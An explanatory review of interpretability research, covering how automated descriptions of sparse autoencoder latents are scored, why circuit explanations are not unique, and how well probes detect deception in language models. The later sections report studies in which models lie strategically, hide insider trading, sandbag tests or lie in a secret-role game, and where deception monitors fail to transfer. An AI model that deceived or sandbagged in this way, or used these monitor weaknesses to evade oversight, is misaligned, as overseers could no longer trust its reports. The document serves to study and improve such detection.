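Tens of thousands of latents are too many to describe by hand, so researchers use language models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), uses the usual method. A language model describes in a sentence or two what the ten texts that most strongly activate a latent have in common. A second model, given only that description, then predicts where the latent activates on a set of test texts. In *simulation* scoring, it predicts how strongly the latent activates, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In *detection*, it predicts only whether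 each text activates the latent. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a text fit the description.

Detection typically tests a description on the ten texts that activate the latent most strongly and ten random texts that don't activate it. This test is too easy. Suppose a latent responds to lies, but its ten strongest texts all show a fictional villain deceiving someone. One describer might write "lies" and another "fictional villains", and both descriptions could score well.

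| Text | Activation | Fits "lies" | Fits "fictional villains" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iago tells Othello that his wife is unfaithful | 9 | yes | yes |
| The wolf pretends to be a grandmother | 8 | yes | yes |
| A car dealer hides a fault from a buyer | 3 | yes | no |
| A poker player bluffs | 2 | yes | no |
| A villain truthfully explains his plan | 0 | no | yes |
| A wicked dragon burns a village | 0 | no | yes |
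| A recipe for soup | 0 | no | no |
| A weather forecast | 0 | no | no |

If the test uses only the first two texts and the last two, both descriptions are right every time. On all eight, "lies" is still right every time, but "fictional villains" is right on only four, no better than chance. The middle four texts distinguish the two descriptions, and a test made of the texts that activate the feature most strongly and a few random ones will rarely include any like them.

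Real scores also fall on harder tests. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores when all the test texts are random than when they include those that activate the feature most strongly. Showing the describer weaker examples too can partly remedy this. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) does so by taking four texts from each of ten levels of activation.

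Low-level features have the same problem. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines latents that seem to detect a token's first letter and concludes that they instead respond to something like "the letter near the start". For latents that covered every token starting with the letter, the broader description "contains the letter" scored 0.78 on a balanced test, compared with 0.56 for "starts with the letter". The test did not penalise descriptions for being too broad.

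### Similar descriptions, different scores

To see how much chance affects the scores, van der Ben and colleagues took each latent, drew ten texts at random from the 100 that activated it most strongly, and had a language model describe the latent. They repeated this five times. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent gets the same score every time, and 0 means one score doesn't help predict the next. Reliability for simulation scores was about zero in both language models they studied. For detection scores, it was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other.

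Rewording a description and testing it on the same texts had much less effect, with a reliability of 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation. Descriptions from different draws were also similar in meaning, according to two automatic measures. So either small differences between descriptions strongly affect the scores, or the scores depend mostly on which texts are in the test. Either way, a single score is weak evidence about a single latent. Averages over many latents varied much less, so researchers could still compare the average scores of abstract and low-level latents.

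### A neuron with three meanings

The problem predates sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the strongest sentences from the question site Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. Those from novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of coats and cases. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

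Neuron 221 was typical. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, compared with 14 percent of random sets, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Random directions in the activation space produced patterns as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators' mistakes, but mainly to how BERT's activations are arranged. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of sentences ranks highest in each. Neither cause depends much on how abstract a concept is.

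Latents fire on far fewer inputs than these neurons do, which ought to help, but the choice of text still matters. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents on two collections of general web text and listed the ten with the best simulation scores on each. The two lists shared fewer latents than expected by chance. The collections are so similar that this difference can hardly come from latents being specific to one kind of text, though some may be. Someone who labels a latent "deception" after reading fiction should therefore check the label on emails and computer code too.

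### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the procedure to untrained networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the larger models, fuzzing scores were about as high for the random networks as for the trained ones. As a control, they replaced each token's input with new random numbers every time the token occurred, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

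A random network still represents different tokens differently, so an autoencoder can find a latent for the token "cat", and "the word cat" accurately describes that latent. Heap and colleagues expected the random networks to have only simple features like this. To check, they calculated the entropy of the tokens on which each latent fired. This entropy is low if the latent responds to only a few tokens. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random networks, it stayed low at every depth.

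A high score means that a description fits its feature, but descriptions of trivial features can fit as well as descriptions of abstract ones. A dictionary's average score therefore doesn't show which kind it contains. Retraining the dictionary from other seeds is more informative, because Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no stable latents in a random network.

### Texts that a latent misses

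Descriptions of a latent are based on texts that activate it, so they don't show which relevant texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that activate it. They showed a language model 15 excerpts that activate a latent, had it write ten more like them, and counted how many activated the latent. Including the latent's description in the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many descriptions are too general, so they left it out.

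In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of about a million. Sensitivity also fell as dictionary size increased for all seven types of autoencoder in a second set of smaller dictionaries, including the Matryoshka type. Some latents with good descriptions still had low sensitivity. In one dictionary of about a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 tested latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9 fired on no more than half of the new texts.

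Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain why some failed to activate a latent. Human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that failed as indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83 percent of the texts that activated the latent.

Tian and colleagues don't break sensitivity down by type of feature, and their selection criteria probably excluded many abstract latents. A latent had to fire often enough to provide 15 excerpts from two million tokens, and it had to keep firing on at least 90 percent of those excerpts after the researchers cut them to ten tokens on either side. In the largest dictionaries, 79 percent of latents failed these requirements. A latent that fires on deceit only after several pages of context would have almost no chance of passing.

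### Do abstract features get less consistent explanations?

No study appears to have directly compared how well independent explanations agree for abstract and for low-level features. The closest evidence comes from Ognev and colleagues, who obtained labels separately for each of four models and found that the labels agreed strongly. However, they chose most of the latents partly because their activations were already similar.

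Comparing labels alone would not be enough, because vague labels can match even when the latents differ. Lin and colleagues list one latent for phrases that signify quality, reliability or suitability and another for phrases that describe suitability and appropriateness. The labels are nearly the same, but the second latent depends on a much wider stretch of text, scoring 4.07 bits on their measure of how widely the influence on a latent spreads, compared with 1.50 for the first. Human labels can be just as vague. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) counts only 235 different labels among 722 expert-labelled latents, and 101 of those latents share the label "plural nouns". The latents come from two models and many layers, so some may well represent the same thing.

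The right test also depends on the kind of feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends testing descriptions on difficult negative examples, and notes that a grammatical feature should still activate when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not. For a feature described as "lies", a difficult negative example would be text about an honest villain. For a feature described as "words starting with 'Tor'", it would be a word with those letters in the middle.

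Van der Ben and colleagues also cut all their texts to 32 tokens, which are enough to recognise "Tor" but often too few to recognise a lie. If the excerpts leave out what makes a text deceptive, describers will have to guess, and their explanations of an abstract latent could disagree more even if the latent itself is stable.

### Many circuits for one small task

Researchers also try to explain whole behaviours by finding a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. A complete explanation specifies where the circuit is and what algorithm it carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations are unique, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

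One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, for example

a XOR b = (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

a XOR b = (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by choosing which of its activations count as logical 0 and which as logical 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we draw the line between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we draw it between 1 and 2. The other neurons in a circuit rule out some interpretations, but an average of 536 consistent ones remained for each circuit.

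The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. They tested each candidate match with an *interchange intervention*, in which they ran the network on one input, replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

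The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 in networks with five. No network of any size had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off at about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do many things with the same neurons.

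XOR is a very concrete task, so the rival explanations found for it don't support the strong claim that abstract features are especially unstable. A circuit for detecting deceit would presumably involve many more components and might therefore allow more interpretations, but these experiments don't test that.

### Two analysts and one language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a real language model, so the result depends on how the analyst searches. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this dependence in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom were in the kitchen, and Tom handed a plate to" with the right name, "Anna".

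Mahale tested combinations of options from published methods for seven choices that an analyst has to make, including how to score connections, what to substitute for the parts left out and how many connections to keep. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved.

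There were nine different statements. If n_c combinations lead to statement c, and N is the total number of combinations that produced a circuit, then the probability that two of them lead to different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

This came to 73.2 percent. The most common statement, found in 41.1 percent of the combinations, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in the early layers, and the second most common, found in 28.5 percent, attributed it to a few components, mainly in the late layers. Mahale proposes that regulators accept such a statement as evidence only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it, and tests thresholds of 80, 90 and 95 percent. No statement reached even the 80 percent threshold, including those in the coarsest wording.

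Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits with equal numbers of connections, statements about which layers mattered most differed in 27.1 percent of pairs, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits of the same sizes. The analyses find something real in the network, but they don't identify it reliably enough for an audit. The task, like XOR, is also far simpler than recognising deceit.

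### Treating explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research is open to errors like the one in a 2009 brain-scan study, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. In that study, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon and found brain regions that apparently responded to human emotions, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

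The first step is to declare which questions the explanation must answer about the network (for example, what it would output if a certain activation changed), which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures the difference between two answers. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them rather than the one their method happened to find. They should also state their uncertainty and repeat the analysis on randomised networks. Twenty of these are enough for a test at the usual 5 percent level, because a result that is no better than chance would beat all twenty only once in 21 times.

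To break a tie, a researcher has to either add questions that separate the explanations, such as a test with an honest villain to separate "lies" from "fictional villains", or justify a narrower set of permitted explanations. The paper recommends adding questions, especially targeted interventions, when a network has several redundant pathways for the same behaviour. Narrowing the set works better when the permitted explanations are so flexible that many of them fit.

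### When different explanations are compatible

Different explanations don't always conflict. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) disputes the assumption that a network has a single natural decomposition, and argues that the best description depends on our purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the level of an explanation is also separate from the abstractness of the feature. For example, we can explain a deceit latent at a low level by listing the weights that activate it, and a "Tor" latent at a high level by describing its role in recognising names.

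Méloux and colleagues accept that such explanations can coexist. They call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different neurons.

Researchers can check whether two explanations conflict by looking for an intervention on which their predictions differ. Suppose one researcher says a latent detects deceit, and another says it compares what a speaker believes with what the speaker states. If changing the represented belief to match the statement always switches the latent off, the explanations are compatible, and the second adds detail. If the latent stays on, at least one of them is wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a formal version of this idea, *causal abstraction*, in which groups of neurons correspond to the variables of a simpler model.

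*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used similar tests on circuits for a copying task, in which a model reads A B C D … A B C and has to predict D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Activations from common and rare tokens were also interchangeable. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to switch between two rules, and the tests detected a difference in those networks.

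Mahale argues that the GPT-2 circuits are not equivalent in this way. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of examples, which is barely better than chance given how accurate they were (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a third of the circuits had only ten of the network's 32,491 connections. Circuits that small were right about half the time, so many of them probably don't perform the task at all. Among the most accurate circuits, kappa mostly measures whether they make the same rare mistakes. Exchanging activations, as Makou and colleagues did, would be a better test of whether the circuits work the same way.

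In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first describing either algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. If both networks use the same algorithm, a variant of the first should be as likely to resemble the second network as the first. If they use different algorithms, it should nearly always resemble the first. The score is 1 when a variant is equally likely to resemble either network and 0 when it always resembles the same one.

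The method was tested on six algorithms designed to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks built for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, while the score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. An intermediate score can therefore indicate that two networks share a general strategy but differ in its details.

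Applying this to deceit would require knowing which components lie outside the circuit. Sun and Toneva warn that for a behaviour as broad as predicting the next word, a search may return the entire model as the circuit, which would leave nothing outside it to alter.

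## Evidence on deception

For "deception" to name one stable feature, a network would need an internal property that is present whenever it states a known falsehood, leaves out an important fact, bluffs or hides its plans, but absent when it writes fiction, makes an honest mistake or discusses somebody else's lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This is hard to detect because properties that are easier to detect don't occur in the same cases.

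| Response | Contains a falsehood | Model knows the truth | Aims to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false report about a trade | yes | yes | yes |
| A sales pitch that omits a known fault | no | yes | yes |
| A villain's lie in a short story | yes | yes | no |
| A wrong date, given in good faith | yes | no | no |
| An essay on famous frauds | no | yes | no |

Only the aim to mislead separates the false report and the sales pitch from the rest.

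Templeton and colleagues cautioned that representing deception is different from engaging in it. A model has to represent Iago's lies to summarise *Othello*, but it isn't lying when it does so. A model that does lie about its plans may produce text that never mentions deceit. Since labels come from the text that activates a latent, one labelled "deception" could easily represent the topic rather than deception by the model.

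### How a probe gets its direction

A deception probe needs no dictionary. Researchers collect responses labelled deceptive or honest, average the model's activations over each response to get a vector x, and choose weights w and an offset b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 for the deceptive responses and close to 0 for the honest ones. The direction of the probe is w. A simpler method subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the difference as w.

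Either way, anything that tends to differ between the two groups can end up in the direction. Suppose three coordinates record whether a statement is false, whether the model aims to mislead, and whether it is playing a character. Contrast set A compares role-played lies, at (1, 1, 1), with plain honest answers, at (0, 0, 0). Contrast set B compares sales pitches that omit a fault, at (0, 1, 0), with pitches that disclose it, at (0, 0, 0). Subtracting the averages gives

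w_A = (1, 1, 1) and w_B = (0, 1, 0),

with a cosine similarity of 0.58. By the usual threshold of 0.7, these are different features. Probe A also gives a novelist's false sentence, at (1, 0, 1), a score of 2 and the dishonest sales pitch a score of 1, so it ranks fiction as more deceptive than fraud. Yet this imaginary network has exactly one direction for the aim to mislead. If half of the honest examples in set A were fiction, its direction would become (½, 1, ½), and the similarity would rise to 0.82.

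Real contrast sets can also separate such properties. For example, *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) uses 36 roles, including a "feigned novice", who hides knowledge, and an "honest novice", who lacks it.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that early work looked for truth rather than deception. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and Marks and Tegmark found that a single direction in the activations could often separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that probes could fail when the statements were negated. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied the intention to deceive. They gave a model the same factual sentences under instructions to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and trained a probe to distinguish the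 two cases.

Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score means the probe ranks the pair wrongly more often than correctly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading and on models that deliberately underperformed on tests (*sandbagging*). But it sometimes flagged entirely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction.

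### Sixteen kinds of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested how much the contrast set affects probe performance. They trained 2,000 probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, while varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7 percent and the facts 2.5 percent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0 percent.

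A probe depends on how the instructions describe dishonesty, and hardly at all on whether its training sentences are about whales or history. A feature tied to particular words would lack this stability across topics. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect intent rather than content. The result fits the three-coordinate example just as well, because a new pair of instructions may change what else differs between the honest and deceptive groups.

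They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten data sets of the model's own responses.

| Probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| General instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate samples | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each data set | 0.797 |

The last figure is a best case, since Natarajan and colleagues picked each winner after seeing the results, and with 16 candidates some would win by luck. But luck doesn't explain all of the gain. When they chose the winner on half of a data set, it also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. On artificial data sets, each covering one known type of deception, the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types. It ranked in the top three for eight types,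 compared with three expected by chance.

Targeted probes improved most over the general probe on a data set in which models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned. The best targeted probe scored 0.697 there, and the general probe scored 0.374. In one case, the model played a spokesperson for an aircraft maker and gave a truthful answer to an awkward safety question, but the general probe flagged it as deceptive, perhaps because the answer conflicted with the role.

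The 16 types of deception don't require 16 separate directions, since the scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, correlated with one another at 0.84 or more. The probe for counterfeits did not correlate strongly with any other. Probes trained on part of a data set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the responses in each set, but a probe trained this way can rely on quirks of the set that have nothing to do with deception.

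### General directions that narrow training misses

A probe may fail to transfer even when the network has a single direction that would work on every dataset. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but nearly all failed (AUC about 0.55) on *sycophantic* lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and on statements made after a request to play a dishonest person. However, one probe trained on all the data did well on every set.

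After removing the general directions from the activations, Ying and colleagues still found directions that separated true from false within a single kind of statement and almost nowhere else. They conclude that directions with many degrees of generality coexist. An interpreter who finds different truth directions in different data may therefore be finding different ones among many that exist, depending on the training set.

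A general direction found this way might still be a mix of specific ones. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility because steering a smaller Llama model along its general direction made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along most specific directions made it slightly better. The effects were small, and the test contained only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts.

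They also found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes agree. It accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version weighted by Σ, the covariance of the test activations, accounted for 98 percent:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

Two deception probes' scores on the test data can be highly correlated even when the cosine between the probes' directions is low. This happens when the directions differ mostly in dimensions along which the activations barely vary, so the probes still rank responses almost identically. A low cosine can therefore exaggerate how much the explanations disagree.

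Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also improved transfer from narrow training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They expressed the same training data in principal components and kept only 8 to 15 of them, which raised the scores to about 0.93 and 0.83. They needed labelled examples from the test settings to choose those components, so the result shows that a transferable subspace exists but not how a monitor could find it. When a language model chose components from descriptions alone, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

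According to the descriptions, the components the original probe relied on most were about surface features of the role-play scenarios, while those that transferred expressed the contrast more abstractly. The weak claim predicts the opposite. But the evidence is thin, because each description is based on 16 examples and nobody tested whether the components affect the model's behaviour.

### Lies with and without instructions

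Most training data comes from models that researchers told to lie, but auditors worry about models that lie without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared both kinds of lying in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to fabricate or omit a fact, while others only described a situation in which doing so would be advantageous.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
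|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.89 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on deceptive and honest responses. Probes that also classified the type of deception did much worse. When trained on instructed lies, they correctly classified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions. Deception in general seems to transfer better than its two subtypes, although the best general probe was trained on a different token position.

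The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Both values are below 0.7 but far above the roughly 0.01 typical of two random directions in this space. The directions are therefore partly similar, and neither "the same feature" nor "different features" describes them well.

Luikham's probes detected lies best from the tokens of the response, but the directions that steered the model best came from the last token of the prompt, before the response began. At that token, a probe could barely predict which spontaneous responses would be deceptive (0.53), and the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost at right angles, with similarities of 0.05 and 0.01. Yet subtracting either direction reduced lying. In the spontaneous scenarios where the model normally fabricated something, subtracting the instructed direction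 made 97 percent of responses honest and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86 percent honest, compared with 35 percent for random directions.

Here the effect on behaviour was much more reproducible than the direction that produced it. The evidence comes from a few scenarios. Luikham also measured the similarities at layer 35 but steered layers 19 to 32. The 35 percent figure for random directions suggests that many of these fabrications were easy to remove.

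Transfer was far worse in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), which trained several types of probe on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four sets of lies from a public benchmark. The table gives the AUC of an ordinary linear probe at two depths of Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. The last column gives a ceiling from probes trained on half of each test set. These probes used activations at the greater depth, taken from a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

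| Lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about the model itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to avoid helping with harm | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUC of 0.13 indicates a systematic error, since reversing the probe's scores would give 0.87. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the network represents safety-driven denials in the opposite way to plain fabrications. The probe may also have learned something unrelated to lying that is less common in denials, which resemble refusals. Neither depth was consistently better in this test, and no single type of lie was always the best training data.

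Moustafa and colleagues also replaced the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with sparse autoencoder latents. The average AUC on each test set changed by 0.04 or less, so the autoencoder neither caused the poor transfer nor fixed it.

### Turning "deception" up and down

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, checked whether latents with deception labels are active when a model lies. They wrote the transcript of a game between two teams and made the model the secret leader of one. The other players ask which team it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models they tested lied at least once, although some had only a few trials.

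When the model lied, latents in a Gemma dictionary with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive. Only a latent for secrecy fired reliably. DeLeeuw and colleagues then adjusted more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B. The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, whether they turned "tactical deception and misdirection methods" down to −1 or up to +1. By contrast, turning down a latent for bananas kept bananas out of the text.

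Incorrect labels are the most likely explanation. If these latents respond to text about deception, they should not activate when the model says it is a Snail, and turning them down should not make it honest. Keeping a topic out of the text, as with the banana latent, would then be easier than changing the model's goal. A fairer test would be to check whether turning down the deception latents keeps stories about con artists out of the text.

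Feature splitting could add to the problem by dividing deception among many latents. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found an example outside deception. In a small Qwen model, suppressing any one of three latents left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of the content with placeholder text. They also found that a latent labelled as a disclaimer about being an AI eliminated such disclaimers when turned up far enough, so turning up one latent at one strength is evidently a weak test of what it does.

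Weak steering is a less convincing explanation, because these latents can affect the model's behavior. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), researchers adjusted a group of latents that included the same "tactical deception" latent in the same model. Turning the group down made the model far more likely to affirm that it was conscious, and turning it up had the opposite effect. Nobody knows which answer is honest, but the adjustment also changed the model's accuracy on factual questions. The effect on claims of consciousness appeared only after prompts that directed the model's attention to itself, so perhaps these latents don't matter in the game.

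Perhaps no single feature controls lying. Luikham's results count against the most pessimistic version of this view, because single directions suppressed fabrication in a closely related model. Those directions came from examples of the model's own honest and deceptive behaviour rather than from a dictionary of labelled latents, and nobody has tested them in the Snail game.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they analysed latents without using their labels. On 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of latent activity separated responses that made the trade from those that refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", and making an illegal trade is different from lying about it.

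### One signature for every lie?

The boldest claim for a common property comes from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*. It concerns *residual rank*, which measures how many directions a model's activations spread over. The activations for all the tokens of a text form a matrix, whose singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure its extent along successive directions. The residual rank is

1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

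the share that the eight largest leave out. Nyoma argues that a model that knows the truth while stating a falsehood holds competing information, which should raise this number.

In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, instructed lies had a higher residual rank than honest answers to the same questions in every pair (18, 40 and 34 pairs). When two of the models made up their own lies in a bluffing game, the lie also had the higher residual rank in every pair (24 and 11 pairs).

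Nyoma tested whether wrong answers alone could explain the higher residual rank by training one copy of GPT-2 to lie after a trigger and another to give the same wrong answers without having learned the right ones. The lying copy's residual rank was more than twice as high. Nyoma also padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, and the result held in all 20 pairs. However, the padding repeated a single neutral word, so it added little of the variety found in an elaborate role-play instruction. The bluffing game is a better control because its honest condition was also a game, but it includes only 35 pairs. In the smallest model, honest errors also had a higher residual rank, so a monitor without a matching honest answer could mistake uncertainty for deceit.

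Even a perfect result would not show that a deception feature exists, because the representations of two lies can each spread over many directions without sharing any.

Nyoma's linear probes are more relevant to our question. To compare models whose activations have no common coordinates, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one of three model families then detected lies in the others with a mean AUC of 0.93, or 0.82 when the method of eliciting the lies also changed. A probe trained on English lies about capital cities scored 1.00 in four other languages, even when the prompts were equal in length. Transfer between model families was less robust. With prompts of equal length, it still worked between two families, but transfers involving the third failed, with one score falling from 0.96 to almost zero. Adding or subtracting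 the deception direction never turned an honest answer into a coherent lie, or a lie into the truth, in eight attempts at each.

### Which examples are really deceptive?

These scores are valid only if the labels are right. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have reliable enough examples of strategic deception to test a detector.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to play outside may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers have to change what the other party seems to believe and see whether the behaviour adapts.

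Models may also be role-playing in tests of deception. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. A model playing a part may not be deceiving anyone, just as an actor who delivers false lines isn't deceiving the audience. Most of the models that Smith and colleagues questioned also rated these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users.

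Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. After Gemini read in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly under questioning that Smith and colleagues doubt it was lying. Researchers who label a response by comparing it with what the model said in another context would count this as a lie.

Several workarounds have the same problem. Researchers can look for known falsehoods instead of deception, but they still have to establish what the model believes. They can use written reasoning that states a plan to deceive, but then they can't tell whether a detector works on unwritten plans. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that act as well as talk, because an agent's actions can contradict its stated beliefs.

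When a deception probe fails to transfer between data sets, the labels may be at fault. A perfect detector of strategic deception would score badly on a data set made up mostly of role-play labeled "deceptive" and well on an accurately labeled one, so it would look unstable. Such labels can also inflate the score of a probe that detects role-play, if the test set contains more role-play labeled the same way.

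Even with better labels, there may be no single deception feature to find. Smith and colleagues compare deception with a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may play many discovered attacks without any component that represents them, because each one emerges separately from the search. Language models probably don't work quite like this, but a pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause. Smith and colleagues expect simpler, reflexive forms of deception to have separate mechanisms by default.

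### Would a concrete property do any better?

None of these studies tested a concrete property on equally varied data. A probe for bananas trained on recipes that contain the word "banana" could well do badly too if it were tested on a French shopping list, a botanical description of the genus *Musa*, a joke about slipping on a peel, and a story in which a monkey eats a banana that is never named. Low-level latents already have unexpected gaps, such as the "starts with S" latent that failed to fire on "short".

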